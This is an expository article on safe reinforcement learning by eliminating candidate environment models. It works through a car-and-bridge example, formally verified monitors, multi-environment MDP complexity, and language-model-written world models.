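# Learning the true environment by eliminating candidate models during safe exploration

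## The problem and a worked example

Learning by model elimination lets a machine learn how its environment responds to its actions. Engineers start with a list of models, which are possible descriptions of the environment. The machine takes only actions that would be safe whichever model is true, observes the results, and eliminates the models they contradict. The method is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour from the rewards it collects, and it also draws on control engineering and the mathematical verification of software. It is meant for cars, drones and other machines that must learn while they work, where a single mistake can be irreversible.

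### Agents, models and value

The *agent* is whatever makes the decisions, such as the control software of a car. The *environment* is everything that responds to them. A *state* describes the environment at one moment, for example by a car's position and speed. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, such as braking for one second. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), describes learning as a cycle in which the agent observes the state, applies an action, and then observes the next state and a *reward*, a single number that measures how well the agent is doing.

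A *transition* is one turn of this cycle without the reward. It consists of the state before the action, the action, and the state after it, written (s, a, s′). For example, if a car travelling at 20 metres per second brakes for one second and its speedometer then shows 16, that is one transition.

A *policy* is a rule that picks an action based on what the agent has observed so far. Textbooks often use a narrower definition, as Gammelli and colleagues do, in which the policy depends only on the current state. An agent that is still learning needs the broader one, because testing its brakes may give it good reason to act differently at the same place and speed.

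The *value* of a policy is the total reward it can expect to collect, usually with later rewards counting for less:

V = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here E is the average over all random outcomes, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now. Value can be high where the immediate reward is low, as on a dull stretch of road that leads somewhere good.

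A *model* describes how actions change the state. In general, it gives a probability p(s′ | s, a) to every next state s′, for each state s and action a. A model is deterministic if, for each state and action, one next state has probability 1. The formula for value averages over the outcomes that a model predicts, so the same policy can have a high value under one model and a disastrously low value under another.

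The agent has a list of *candidate models*, each a complete proposal for p, but does not know which is right. The *true model* is the candidate whose predictions are always correct, if there is one. Bordais and Raskin (2026) study a general form of this problem in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*. Their candidates share the same states and actions and differ only in their transition probabilities. The agent sees the state at every step but never sees which candidate is operating, and that candidate stays fixed. They score a policy either by its result under the worst candidate or, when the candidates have known starting probabilities, by its average result. Safe exploration takes the worst-case view of safety because a policy with an excellent average result can still lead to a crash under one candidate.

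### Where one mistake is final

An agent without a model usually learns by trial and error. Under a common method, ε-greedy, it takes the action it rates highest most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε, because an untried action might be better. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the agent repeatedly reaches a fork where one of the two roads is fatal. Even if it already rates the safe road higher, it will take the fatal one on about one approach in twenty, so its chance of surviving a hundred approaches is roughly 0.6 percent.

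In a simulator this hardly matters, since the programmer can restart the run. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives examples where a restart is impossible: a drone cannot crash thousands of times in the real world, and a medical system cannot try out dangerous treatments on patients. Even most learning algorithms with formal guarantees depend on trying all possible behaviours, according to *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025). This approach is sound if the agent can make up for any bad stretch by doing well afterwards, but a self-driving car cannot undo a crash by driving well later.

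Plaut and colleagues use a small example, the "Heaven or Hell" problem, to show that a cleverer algorithm alone cannot solve this problem. An agent has two actions. One leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever, and nothing indicates which is which. The agent has to pick one and cannot improve its odds, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result. A guarantee requires some further assumption or source of information, and Plaut and colleagues sort the existing work by which one it uses: an assumption that every error is recoverable, a mentor whom the agent can ask, or prior knowledge of the environment.

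Using a list of candidate models requires only modest prior knowledge, namely that the environment works in one of the listed ways. The list does not solve the Heaven or Hell problem if it contains both versions and the agent has only two actions. It helps where a third action is acceptable under every candidate, and where harmless observations can rule out candidates.

### The procedure

The whole method fits in four lines:

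1. List the candidate models.
2. Take only actions that are safe under every candidate still on the list.
3. Observe the transition.
4. Remove each candidate that the transition contradicts, and return to line 2.

An action is *safe under a model* if, supposing that model is true, the agent can still stay out of forbidden states forever after taking it. Avoiding harm in the next second is not enough, because a car can be undamaged but already unable to stop in time.

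Fulton and Platzer (2019) set out the procedure in this form in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*. Earlier work on formally verified learning had mostly assumed that designers have one accurate model and need only keep the agent within its limits. Fulton and Platzer wanted guarantees for designers who have several plausible models and don't know which is accurate. They proved that the agent never leaves the safe states if an accurate model is on the list. The agent may take only actions that are safe under every model still on the list, so removing a model can only widen its choice of actions.

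In their account, elimination leaves either the true model alone or the true model and others that the agent cannot distinguish from it.

Learning by elimination dates back to at least the 1970s. Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, removed rules that conflicted with new training examples. Adaptive control, the branch of engineering that adjusts a controller to a partly unknown machine, has also worked with finite sets of candidates since at least that decade. In 2019, Fulton and Platzer combined elimination with proofs of safety that hold during learning.

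### A car and a bridge

In this example, a car approaches a bridge at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour). A side road turns off just before the bridge. The car can stop there and take the side road, a 10-minute detour, or drive on and cross the bridge in 2 minutes.

The control software lacks two facts, the strength of the brakes and the surface of the bridge. The brakes slow the car by 2, 4 or 8 metres per second every second, depending on their condition and the load. The bridge is either firm or icy, and a car that enters an icy bridge always crashes, at any speed. Three braking strengths and two surfaces make six candidate models. In the true model, the brakes slow the car by 4 metres per second every second and the bridge is firm.

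To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the speedometer is exact, braking is constant, and the approach road is dry under all six candidates, so nothing the car does on the approach depends on the bridge's surface. The car has no camera or thermometer that could reveal ice from a distance.

A car travelling at speed v with deceleration b stops in a distance of v²/(2b). Fulton and Platzer use the same expression for the gap that a car must keep from an obstacle when its maximum braking is an unknown parameter. At 20 metres per second, the stopping distance is 400/4 = 100 metres for the weakest brakes (b = 2 m/s²), 50 metres for b = 4 and 25 metres for b = 8. One second of braking reduces the speed to 18, 16 or 12 metres per second, respectively.

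| Candidate | Stopping distance from 20 m/s | Speed after 1 s of braking | Result of entering the bridge | After a reading of 16 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, firm | 100 m | 18 m/s | Crosses in 2 minutes | Removed |
| 2, icy | 100 m | 18 m/s | Crash | Removed |
| 4, firm (true) | 50 m | 16 m/s | Crosses in 2 minutes | Survives |
| 4, icy | 50 m | 16 m/s | Crash | Survives |
| 8, firm | 25 m | 12 m/s | Crosses in 2 minutes | Removed |
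| 8, icy | 25 m | 12 m/s | Crash | Removed |

At the start, the car must drive in a way that is safe under all six candidates. Entering the bridge is forbidden in three of them, so the car has to be able to stop at the turn-off. In two of the six, stopping takes 100 metres, so the car has to start braking at least that far away. This caution is justified while those two candidates remain. If the brakes had a strength of 2 and the car started braking only 50 metres before the bridge, it would reach the bridge at about 14 metres per second.

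Now the car brakes for one second, with at least 100 metres of road left. The test is safe under every candidate, because even under the most pessimistic one the car only needs to brake at once. The speedometer then shows 16 metres per second. All four candidates with a braking strength of 2 or 8 predicted a different speed, so the software removes them, leaving two of the original six. The car can now brake later: on its next approach at 20 metres per second, it can wait until 50 metres before the turn-off.

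The two remaining models (4 and firm, 4 and icy) make the same predictions for the approach road and the detour, so more braking tests can't separate them. Bordais and Raskin call a state-action pair distinguishing for two environments if its transition probabilities differ between them. The only such pair here is standing at the bridge and driving onto it. That action ends in a crash under one of the models, so line 2 of the procedure rules it out. Since no safe test can separate the two models, both stay on the list however long the car drives.

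The car therefore takes the detour. With a reward of −1 per minute of travel and no discounting, the car's policy has a value of −10 for the trip, while a driver who knew the bridge was firm would get −2.

An optimistic agent would do better in this case. In *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, Sunehag and Hutter (2012) also start from a finite list of deterministic environments and remove each one that an observation contradicts. Their agent, however, always acts as if the most rewarding environment still on the list is the true one. It would assume that the bridge is firm, drive on and arrive after 2 minutes. If the bridge had been icy, it would have made the same choice on the same evidence. Sunehag and Hutter prove that such an agent eventually collects all the reward still available to it. An agent that had wrecked the car would meet this standard trivially, because no policy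 does better than any other after the crash. Plaut and colleagues raise this objection to guarantees that measure an agent's performance only from the position its own errors have put it in.

The example is small enough to work out by hand, but it already raises most of the method's difficulties. Someone has to draw up the list of candidates and justify including 2, 4 and 8. The software has to establish that an action is safe forever under a model, though it can only compute a limited way ahead, and the car needs a rule for what to do if no action is safe under all the surviving models. A real speedometer might show 16.7, and it is not obvious which candidates that reading contradicts. The one-second test was easy to find, but an agent with hundreds of possible actions has to decide which experiment is worth running, and it cannot check millions of candidates, or a continuous range of braking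 strengths, one at a time. Two models survived, and it is unclear whether one can say in advance which models the agent will never be able to tell apart, or what the agent gains by narrowing the truth down to such a set. Finally, the method has to deal with the possibility that the brakes have a strength of 3, which is not on the list, or that the bridge was firm yesterday and froze overnight.

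## Writing down the candidate models

The six candidates for the car and the bridge predict what each action will do, but they have no rule for deciding which actions are safe, so we worked that out by hand. In Fulton and Platzer's version of the method, each candidate comes with its own rule and a proof that the rule works.

### What a candidate contains

Take the candidate with brakes of strength 4 and an icy bridge. Let d be the distance to the turn-off in metres and v the speed in metres per second, and suppose the software makes a new decision at least once a second. The complete candidate has five parts:

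- Starting conditions: the car can still stop in time, so v²/8 ≤ d.
- Equations for the environment: d′ = −v and v′ = a, where the prime means "rate of change of" and a is the acceleration. The car stops at v = 0 and does not roll backwards.
- A control rule: the car may always brake (a = −4), but may hold its speed (a = 0) only if v²/8 + v ≤ d.
- A safety condition: d ≥ 0, meaning that the car never passes the turn-off.
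- A proof that a car following the control rule always meets the safety condition, if the equations are right.

Fulton and Platzer combine the first four parts in one formula, which is what the proof has to establish:

init → [{ctrl; plant}*] safe

The formula means that if the starting conditions hold, the safety condition will hold after any number of rounds, each consisting of a control decision (ctrl) and a period of motion (plant, the engineers' word for the physical system). It is written in differential dynamic logic, a language for systems in which a program makes separate decisions while physical quantities change continuously. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks the proof.

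For the car, the proof is by induction on the statement "the car can still stop", or v²/8 ≤ d. This is true at the start, and it implies that d is not negative. No round can make it false. If the car brakes for t seconds, the distance left and the stopping distance v²/8 both shrink by vt − 2t². If the car holds its speed for up to a second, it travels at most v metres, and the control rule has already checked that it can still stop after travelling that far. At 20 metres per second, for example, the car may hold its speed for another second only if it has at least 50 + 20 = 70 metres left.

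The proof depends on the equations. If the brakes really have a strength of 2 and the equations assume another value, the proof is still valid, but it doesn't apply to this car.

The control rule usually allows the agent more than one action. In *Safe AI for CPS*, a talk on joint work with Fulton, Platzer explains that such rules determine "what is safe" but not "what is useful". The agent uses reinforcement learning to choose among the allowed actions based on the rewards.

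### Monitors for actions and transitions

While the car is driving, the software needs quick answers to two questions about each candidate: whether it permits a proposed action, and whether it can explain what just happened. An *action monitor* answers the first question and a *transition monitor* the second. (Fulton and Platzer call them controller monitors and model monitors.)

For the candidate above, the action monitor is the control rule itself. The transition monitor for braking checks whether the new speed v⁺ and the new distance d⁺ satisfy

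v⁺ = v − 4t and d⁺ = d − vt + 2t²

where t is the time since the last decision, at most one second. A car that brakes from 20 metres per second for one second should be travelling at 16 and be 18 metres further on. If the speedometer shows 18, the monitor returns "no" and the software removes the candidate.

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) shows how a theorem prover can derive both monitors automatically. For a transition monitor, the prover starts from the claim that some run of the model leads from the old state to the new one. This claim involves loops and differential equations, which a car can't evaluate while driving, so the prover simplifies it beforehand. It reduces the loop to a single round, solves the equations of motion and proves whatever it can. The monitor is the arithmetic on measured numbers that remains. The time to evaluate it grows in proportion to its length.

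Monitoring the safety condition directly, though simpler, raises the alarm too late, as Mitsch and Platzer point out. In their example, a controller fills a water tank that must not overflow. A monitor that only checks whether the water is above the rim would detect an overflow too late to prevent it. Their action monitor instead limits the inflow to the free space in the tank divided by the longest possible time until the next decision.

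A transition monitor accepts only transitions that provably fit the model, but it may also reject some that fit, because the prover may replace a condition with a stricter one that is easier to check. Mitsch and Platzer use a rejection to trigger a safe fallback action, so a wrong rejection only reduces performance. In model elimination, a wrong rejection could remove the true model and the safety guarantee with it. Fulton and Platzer's proofs assume that this never happens, so anyone who builds such a system has to make sure that the monitors accept every transition their models allow.

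### Generating candidates from a first model

Fulton and Platzer start from one proven model and alter it with *verification-preserving model updates*, because writing a separate proof for every candidate would be slow. Each update turns a model and the script that generates its proof into a new model with a working script. Their library contains five general updates. They recommend applying updates at design time, because the proofs take a lot of computation.

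The simplest update sets an unknown parameter to a specific value. The proof for the car works for any braking strength B, so the update can replace B with 2, 4 or 8 throughout the model and the proof. An automatic version identifies which symbols are parameters and which starting conditions restrict them.

Another update makes an overcautious model less cautious. Designers often replace a changing quantity with its worst possible value to make the proof easier. The update instead uses a closer approximation, taken from a series expansion, and adds steps to the proof to show that this is still a valid bound.

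Models also tend to assume perfect sensors and motors. An update can correct this by adding a disturbance term to the equations for an error that stays constant for a while and then may jump. The control rule then needs wider margins, so the update changes both the rule and the proof.

A fourth update makes a stationary obstacle move. If a robot has to avoid an object at the point (x, y), the update can add equations that move the object in a circle, such as x′ = −y and y′ = x. (The published paper has y′ = −x, evidently a mistake, since that would give a hyperbola.) The robot must then keep its distance from the whole circle, and the proof needs additional steps to describe circular motion.

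The last update needs no initial model. It takes a safety condition and data from earlier runs, and searches exhaustively for differential equations that fit the data. It then works out a safe control rule and proves it correct. This works only for linear equations whose solutions the prover can handle with ordinary arithmetic.

Fulton and Platzer tested a combination of these updates on adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the car in front. In their simulation, an unknown factor multiplied the effect of every acceleration command. They used the disturbance update to add this factor to the model and the parameter update to create candidates with different values for it. In 1,000 training episodes, each with a new random factor, their agent never crashed. An earlier method of theirs, which starts from a single model and lets the agent experiment once that model proves wrong,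 crashed 204 times. They assumed that an accurate model was on the list, so the experiment supports the safety theorem but doesn't measure how often engineers would manage to write such a list.

### How long the list should be

Adding a candidate model can only narrow the agent's choice of actions or leave it unchanged, but omitting one may exclude the true model.

How much an extra candidate restricts the car depends on what it predicts. Replacing the braking strengths 2, 4 and 8 with a finer grid from 2 to 8 in steps of 0.5 gives 13 values, or 26 candidates when each is combined with the two bridge surfaces. The ten extra values take more computing time but don't restrict the car further, since the weakest value is still 2 and the car still has to allow 100 metres for stopping. Adding a strength of 1 would double the stopping distance to 200 metres until a braking test ruled that value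 out. No safe test can rule out the possibility that the bridge is icy, so every trip takes the car eight minutes longer.

The real braking strength may also lie between two grid points. Suppose it is 3. Before any test, the car is safe even with the coarse grid, because it allows 100 metres to stop and needs only 67. After one second of braking, the speedometer shows 17, which matches none of the three candidates, so an exact comparison eliminates them all and leaves the car without a model. The finer grid includes 3, but it would fail in the same way for a strength of 3.3.

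Tolerating small differences can be worse than the empty list it is meant to prevent. Suppose the software keeps every candidate whose prediction is within 1 metre per second of the reading, and the real strength is 3.5. The table shows what happens after a one-second test gives a reading of 16.5.

| Grid | Surviving strengths | Car starts braking at | Distance it needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
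| 2, 4, 8 | 4 | 50 m | 57 m | Enters the bridge at 7 m/s |
| 2, 2.5, 3, … 8 | 2.5 to 4.5 | 80 m | 57 m | Stops in time |

With the coarse grid, the only surviving model has stronger brakes than the real car. Later readings don't rule it out either, because each second of braking differs from its prediction by only 0.5 metres per second. The finer grid works because its spacing is smaller than the tolerance, so a value at or just below the real one always survives.

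A more reliable solution is to let each candidate cover a range, so that there are no gaps between candidates. Mitsch and Platzer represent sensor errors this way, as an unknown value within fixed limits. One candidate for the car could specify a braking strength between 3 and 3.5, with a control rule based on 3. If the real strength is 3.3, this candidate is not eliminated, and the car brakes 67 metres before the turn-off, when 61 would have been enough.

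Finer grids soon require much more computation when several quantities are unknown, because the numbers of possible values multiply. Adding a road slope with ten possible values would turn 26 candidates into 260.

### Candidates written by language models

All the candidates so far are variations that an engineer thought of. A computer could in principle search every possible program for those that reproduce the observations, but *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (2025) notes that this can take too much computation to be practical. Language models can propose plausible programs without an exhaustive search. Since 2024, researchers have used language models to write models of an environment as ordinary code, which other software can test against recorded transitions.

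*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) comes closest to keeping a list of candidates. The agent holds a limited pool of models, each weighted by how well it explains the data. When the best one predicts badly, a language model suggests new ones, and the agent keeps those with the highest weights. Murphy tested it on simulated chemical reactions, blood glucose and a nerve cell, where it needed fewer experiments than the methods he compared it with. It did not always find the right law. In one example, the reaction's rate keeps rising, but after 15 experiments the agent had fitted a curve that levels off.

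Murphy notes that trimming the pool can discard a model that would have been useful later. This would be a serious flaw in safe exploration, because the discarded model might be the only one that predicts a crash. The agent would then allow the dangerous action even though no observation had ruled that model out.

Other recent systems play ARC-AGI-3, a set of video games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with humans, up to a maximum of 100. In *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026), a language model writes a program that must reproduce every recorded transition, and rewrites it after each wrong prediction. The system completed 20 of the 25 public games and scored 78.4, while the same language model on its own scored 1.5. The programs may not account for all of the improvement, because *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei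 and Vahdati, 2026) gave that language model good records of past moves and more time to reason, but no world model, and it scored 79.1.

Lehmann and colleagues also compared ways of using such programs. The programs predicted 88 percent of the tested transitions correctly when a failed check automatically triggered a repair, but only 16 percent when the agent decided when to request a new program. Yet the agent with the less accurate programs scored slightly higher, 88.5 against 83.1. The gap is too small to rank the two after one run each, but the far better predictions clearly did not lead to a better score. With newer language models, the version that let the agent decide when to request programs completed all 25 games.

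Tycho keeps one working program at a time, even when several fit its observations. One game displays the remaining moves as a bar of 64 cells. If the bar shows 63 cells after one move and 61 after two, the player must have started with between 43 and 51 moves. To be safe under every surviving candidate, an agent would plan to finish within 43 moves. Tycho instead picks one of the possible values and plans with it.

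None of these three projects dealt with safety. Murphy's agent picks the most informative experiment and has no list of forbidden outcomes. OPINE-World follows plans that its program predicts will succeed, and treats a failure as useful data. In ARC-AGI-3, a fatal move only ends the attempt, and starting again takes one action.

Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, that accurate predictions are not enough to show that a world model is safe. For example, across the three versions of Tycho that used world models, the programs were running before 22 fatal moves and predicted none of them. Matching past transitions does the job of a transition monitor, but to use such programs for safe exploration, someone would still have to supply a safety condition, a control rule and a proof, which are the other parts of Fulton and Platzer's candidates.

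## Acting safely under every surviving model

Once every candidate has its monitors, the four-line procedure becomes a short program. Fulton and Platzer wrap it around an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, which chooses among the actions the program allows. The candidates not yet ruled out form the *surviving set*.

### The elimination loop

Each round has four steps:

1. Run each surviving candidate's transition monitor on the last transition, and remove the candidates whose monitors return "no". The first round skips this step.
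2. Run the action monitors on every action available in the current state, and keep the actions that all the surviving candidates' monitors accept.
3. Let the learning algorithm choose one of these actions.
4. Carry out the action, observe the new state and the reward, and pass both to the learning algorithm.

The program only has to check the remaining candidates against the last transition. It has already eliminated any that conflict with earlier transitions, so it doesn't need a record of the whole trip.

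Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 130 metres from the turn-off, and each second it can brake or hold its speed. All six candidates permit braking at any time. The candidates with a firm bridge also permit holding speed all the way, so only the icy candidates set a limit. An icy candidate with brakes of strength b permits holding speed v for another second if v²/(2b) + v is no more than the distance left. The table gives the strictest limit among the surviving candidates.

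| Time | Distance left | Speed | Survivors | Distance needed to hold speed | Permitted actions | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 130 m | 20 m/s | 6 | 120 m | Brake, hold | Hold |
| 1 s | 110 m | 20 m/s | 6 | 120 m | Brake | Brake |
| 2 s | 92 m | 16 m/s | 2 | 48 m | Brake, hold | Hold |
| 3 s | 76 m | 16 m/s | 2 | 48 m | Brake, hold | Hold |

Holding the speed for the first second rules out no candidates, because all six predict the same position and speed. The car then has 110 metres left, less than the 120 it would need with the weakest brakes, so it has to brake. Only two candidates match the resulting speed of 16 metres per second, and the limit falls from 120 to 48 metres. If the candidate with the weakest brakes had remained, the limit at three seconds would have been 80 metres, and the car would have had to brake again.

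An action is permitted only if it passes a safety test for each surviving candidate. Eliminating a candidate removes a test, so in any given state it can add permitted actions but never take one away. It may also change nothing. For example, removing only the candidates with a strength of 8 would have left the limit at 120 metres, because the limit depends on the candidates with the weakest brakes.

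### Why the loop is safe

Fulton and Platzer's safety theorem covers every state the agent visits, including those it visits while it is still learning. If the true model is on the starting list, all these states meet the safety condition. The proof is by induction on the number of rounds and keeps track of two facts:

- The true model is still in the surviving set.
- Everything that has happened so far is a possible run of the true model.

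Both facts hold at the start. Suppose they hold after some number of rounds. The next action must pass the action monitor of every surviving model, including the true one, so the true model's control rule permits it. The environment then responds as the true model's equations describe, so the extended history is still a possible run of the true model. The true model's transition monitor accepts the new transition, so the true model stays on the list, and both facts still hold after this round.

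The proof that comes with the true model covers every possible run of that model, however long, so the agent never reaches a forbidden state.

(The printed version of the induction carries forward only that the current state is safe and that the true model survives. This is slightly too weak, because a car 10 metres from the turn-off at 20 metres per second is undamaged but can no longer stop. Keeping track of the whole run closes the gap.)

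The argument doesn't require the agent to know which candidate is true, and it holds for any learning algorithm. Even ε-greedy's random choices are safe, because every permitted action has passed the true model's monitor. The argument also doesn't depend on the proofs for false candidates. A mistake in one of those proofs could make the car too cautious or leave it without a permitted action, but could not let a dangerous action through. Engineers still have to prove every candidate safe, since they don't know which one is true.

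### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem depends on *realizability*, the assumption that the true model is among the candidates. The loop cannot establish this, because a candidate that has survived a thousand transitions may still fail on the next one.

The agent must also start in a state that meets the true model's starting conditions. Since nobody knows which model is true, engineers have to check the starting state against every candidate's conditions. For example, if the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, it has to start at least 100 metres from the turn-off.

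Finally, Fulton and Platzer assume that in each state at least one action is acceptable under all the surviving models. They include this assumption in their definition of the learning processes that the theorem covers, but they don't prove it, and their program doesn't check it. If no action is acceptable under all the surviving models, step 2 produces an empty list and the theorem no longer applies.

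The car meets this requirement because it can brake at any time under all six candidates. Many control problems have a similar emergency action, and the basic loop is enough for them.

### The cruise-control experiment

In their cruise-control simulation, Fulton and Platzer ran 1,000 episodes of at most 100 steps each and kept the unknown acceleration factor constant within each episode. A value ruled out in one episode may be correct in the next, so the guarantee holds only if each episode starts with the full list of candidates.

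An earlier single-model method by the same authors crashed 204 times, while the new agent never crashed and collected more reward. The higher reward is the more informative result, because the theorem already implies that the agent never crashes but doesn't cover reward.

This was a simulation with discrete time steps. Fulton and Platzer also translated the monitors by hand, from the C code that their theorem prover generates into Python, and the safety proof does not cover mistakes in that translation. They chose Python for convenience and point out that a verified compiler could remove both sources of doubt.

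In a second simulation, a car crosses an intersection with another car in it and then has to avoid a pedestrian, who may stay on the sidewalk or step into the crosswalk. The program restores the full list of candidates when the car starts the second task. Restoring candidates can rule out actions that were previously permitted, so the car might begin the new task with no permitted actions. Fulton and Platzer prevent this by requiring every state in which a task can end to be a safe starting state for any task that can follow.

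### A fork with no safe choice

Without an emergency action, the basic loop can lead the agent into a trap. Suppose the car has taken the side road and can shorten the 10-minute detour to 6 minutes by using a narrow one-way lane. The lane ends at a fork where the car can't stop or turn round, so it has to go left or right. Heavy rain has undermined one of the two roads. Under model A the left road collapses when the car drives onto it, and under model B the right road does.

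At the entrance to the lane, A's action monitor accepts entering, because under A the car can go right at the fork. B's monitor accepts it too, because under B the car can go left. Entering the lane is therefore permitted. Driving along it provides no new information, since both models predict an uneventful trip. At the fork, A's monitor accepts only the right road and B's accepts only the left, so the car has no permitted action.

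Both monitors are correct. The trouble is that A's monitor accepts the lane on the assumption that the car will follow A's control rule afterwards, and B's monitor assumes that it will follow B's. The car can't do both. The loop checks the weaker of these two statements, and the car needs the stronger one:

- For each surviving model, there is a policy that is safe under that model.
- There is one policy that is safe under every surviving model.

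If the car reaches the fork while both models are still possible, it faces the Heaven or Hell problem, and no algorithm can guarantee a good outcome. The planning therefore has to keep the car from entering the lane.

### Planning over states and surviving sets

The solution is to plan over pairs (s, J), where s is the state and J is the surviving set. If the agent takes action a and observes the state s′, the new surviving set is

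J′ = { m in J : pₘ(s′ | s, a) > 0 }

where pₘ is the transition probability under model m. This formula removes only the models under which the observation was impossible. Removing a model because the observation was merely improbable requires a statistical test, which can be wrong.

The agent may take an action only if every pair (s′, J′) that could follow under some surviving model is itself safe. Suilen (2024), in *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs*, defines permitted actions in this way. The definition sounds circular, but if there are finitely many states, a program can find the safe pairs by striking out the others:

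1. List all pairs, and strike out those whose state is forbidden.
2. Strike out each pair in which every action could lead to a struck-out pair.
3. Repeat the second step until nothing changes.

In the fork example, suppose a roadside beacon one minute from the lane broadcasts which road is damaged. The car can still choose between the lane and the detour when it is at the beacon.

| State | Surviving set | Permitted actions | Safe pair? |
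|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | A and B | None | No |
| Fork | A | Right | Yes |
| Fork | B | Left | Yes |
| Entrance to the lane | A and B | Detour, beacon | Yes |
| Beacon, "left road damaged" | A | Detour, lane | Yes |
| Beacon, "right road damaged" | B | Detour, lane | Yes |

The program first removes the pairs in which the car has crashed. It then removes the fork with both models possible, because left could lead to a crash under A and right could lead to one under B. The lane is therefore forbidden at the entrance as long as both models survive. The car drives to the beacon, learns which road is damaged, and then takes the lane. Including a minute to the beacon and a minute back, the trip takes 8 minutes instead of 10.

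Planning over pairs lets the program check in advance whether a common safe action will always exist, rather than assume it. Every safe pair has a permitted action, and every permitted action leads to another safe pair. If the starting pair is safe and the true model is on the list, the agent will therefore always have a permitted action. If the starting pair is not safe, no policy can guarantee safety under all the candidates. The engineers then need a different starting point, a new action such as pulling into a place to stop, or evidence that rules out some candidates before the car sets off.

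Eliminating a model still never rules out a permitted action, because a policy that is safe under every model in J is also safe under every model in any subset of J.

The agent only needs to remember the current state and the set of surviving models. Suilen proves that if any policy achieves the goal with probability 1 under every candidate, then so does some policy that depends only on that state and set. The proof covers a broad class of goals, including safety.

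A cruder method is to assume the worst model afresh at every step instead of keeping a set of surviving models. This is safe, but the car would always take the full detour, because it would treat the fork as deadly even after the beacon had identified the damaged road. The true model is unknown, but it doesn't change from one step to the next. Raskin and Sankur (2018), in *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes*, criticise methods that treat the uncertainty at each step as independent, because they don't use what can be learned from the history and tend to be overly pessimistic.

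### How hard the computation is

A Markov decision process is the standard description of an environment with states, actions and transition probabilities. Raskin and Sankur introduced the multiple-environment version, which has a finite list of candidate environments. Bordais and Raskin also study this version. The safety problem is to decide whether some policy avoids the forbidden states with probability 1 under every candidate.

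Staying safe with probability 1 means the same as always staying safe. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) explains that a run that reaches a forbidden state does so after finitely many steps, so reaching that state has a probability above zero. Safety therefore depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their exact probabilities. If two candidates allow exactly the same transitions, the planner can drop one without changing the result.

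Assigning starting probabilities to the candidates doesn't loosen the requirement either. Bordais and Raskin prove that a policy succeeds with probability 1 under the worst candidate exactly when it succeeds with probability 1 on average, as long as every candidate has some chance of being true. The car therefore still couldn't cross the bridge if the candidate in which it is icy had a probability of one in a million.

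The difficulty is the number of possible surviving sets, since n candidates have 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets. That is 63 for the six candidates in the car example and about 67 million for the finer grid of 26. Chatterjee and colleagues give an algorithm that works through these sets recursively. It looks for *revealing* transitions, which are possible under some surviving models and impossible under others. For each one, it solves the smaller problem with the models that would remain and uses the result to mark the transition as safe or unsafe. The surviving set stays the same until a revealing transition occurs, so the algorithm can merge the surviving models into one that allows every transition any of them allows, and solve an ordinary safety problem for that model.

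With |Q| states, |A| actions and |E| candidates, this takes time on the order of |Q|² · |A| · 2^|E|. For a fixed number of candidates, the time grows polynomially with the numbers of states and actions. In general, the problem is *PSPACE-complete*, which means that a computer can solve it using memory that grows polynomially with its size, and that it is at least as hard as any other problem solvable within that limit. The known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case.

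*Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges, 2023) gave the first such result for an unlimited number of environments, but for reaching a target state rather than staying safe. It showed that deciding whether a policy can reach a target state with probability 1 in every environment is PSPACE-complete. Suilen adapted the hardness proof to safety by swapping the target and non-target states, and Chatterjee and colleagues' algorithm shows that polynomial memory is enough.

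The safety problem would be harder if the hidden information could change. When the agent sees only part of a changing state, the problem is EXPTIME-complete, according to Suilen's overview of known results. Here the surviving set can only shrink, so an agent that starts with n candidates passes through at most n different sets in one run. Van der Vegt and colleagues use this property to solve the problem piece by piece. Their software for reaching a target explores only parts of the full set of pairs, and in their tests it outperformed tools designed for the general problem.

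These are worst-case results, and many problems are easier than the number of subsets suggests. In the car example, only four surviving sets can arise before the car enters the bridge: the full set of six candidates and the three pairs that share a braking strength.

The decision can be simple even when there are very many possible sets of surviving candidates. In an example from Chatterjee and colleagues, a deck of cards has one card missing. The player can repeatedly look at the top card and shuffle it back in, or guess which card is missing. There are 52 candidates, and each new card seen rules one out. Any non-empty subset can survive, which makes about 4.5 quadrillion sets. But if a wrong guess is the only forbidden outcome, the safe policy is to guess only when a single candidate is left. Reaching that point takes about 230 draws on average.

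Real sensors may also miss part of the state. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that must keep a separate estimate of the state for each surviving model and drops a model when the observations become impossible under it. Finding the best reward the agent can guarantee over a limited number of steps is again PSPACE-complete.

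### Proving that a safe action always exists

Striking out pairs works for a finite number of states, but a car's speed and position vary continuously. Engineers could round them to a grid, though the guarantee would then depend on the rounding. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), Feng, Zhu and colleagues, including Platzer, instead require a proof at design time that the agent will always have a safe action.

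One method uses a single model with unknown quantities, and the agent tightens upper or lower bounds on them as it learns. In one example, a train has to stop before a certain point on the track. If the driver commands an acceleration u, the train actually accelerates at θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. The control rule assumes the weakest braking that the current bounds allow, so it becomes less strict as the bounds tighten.

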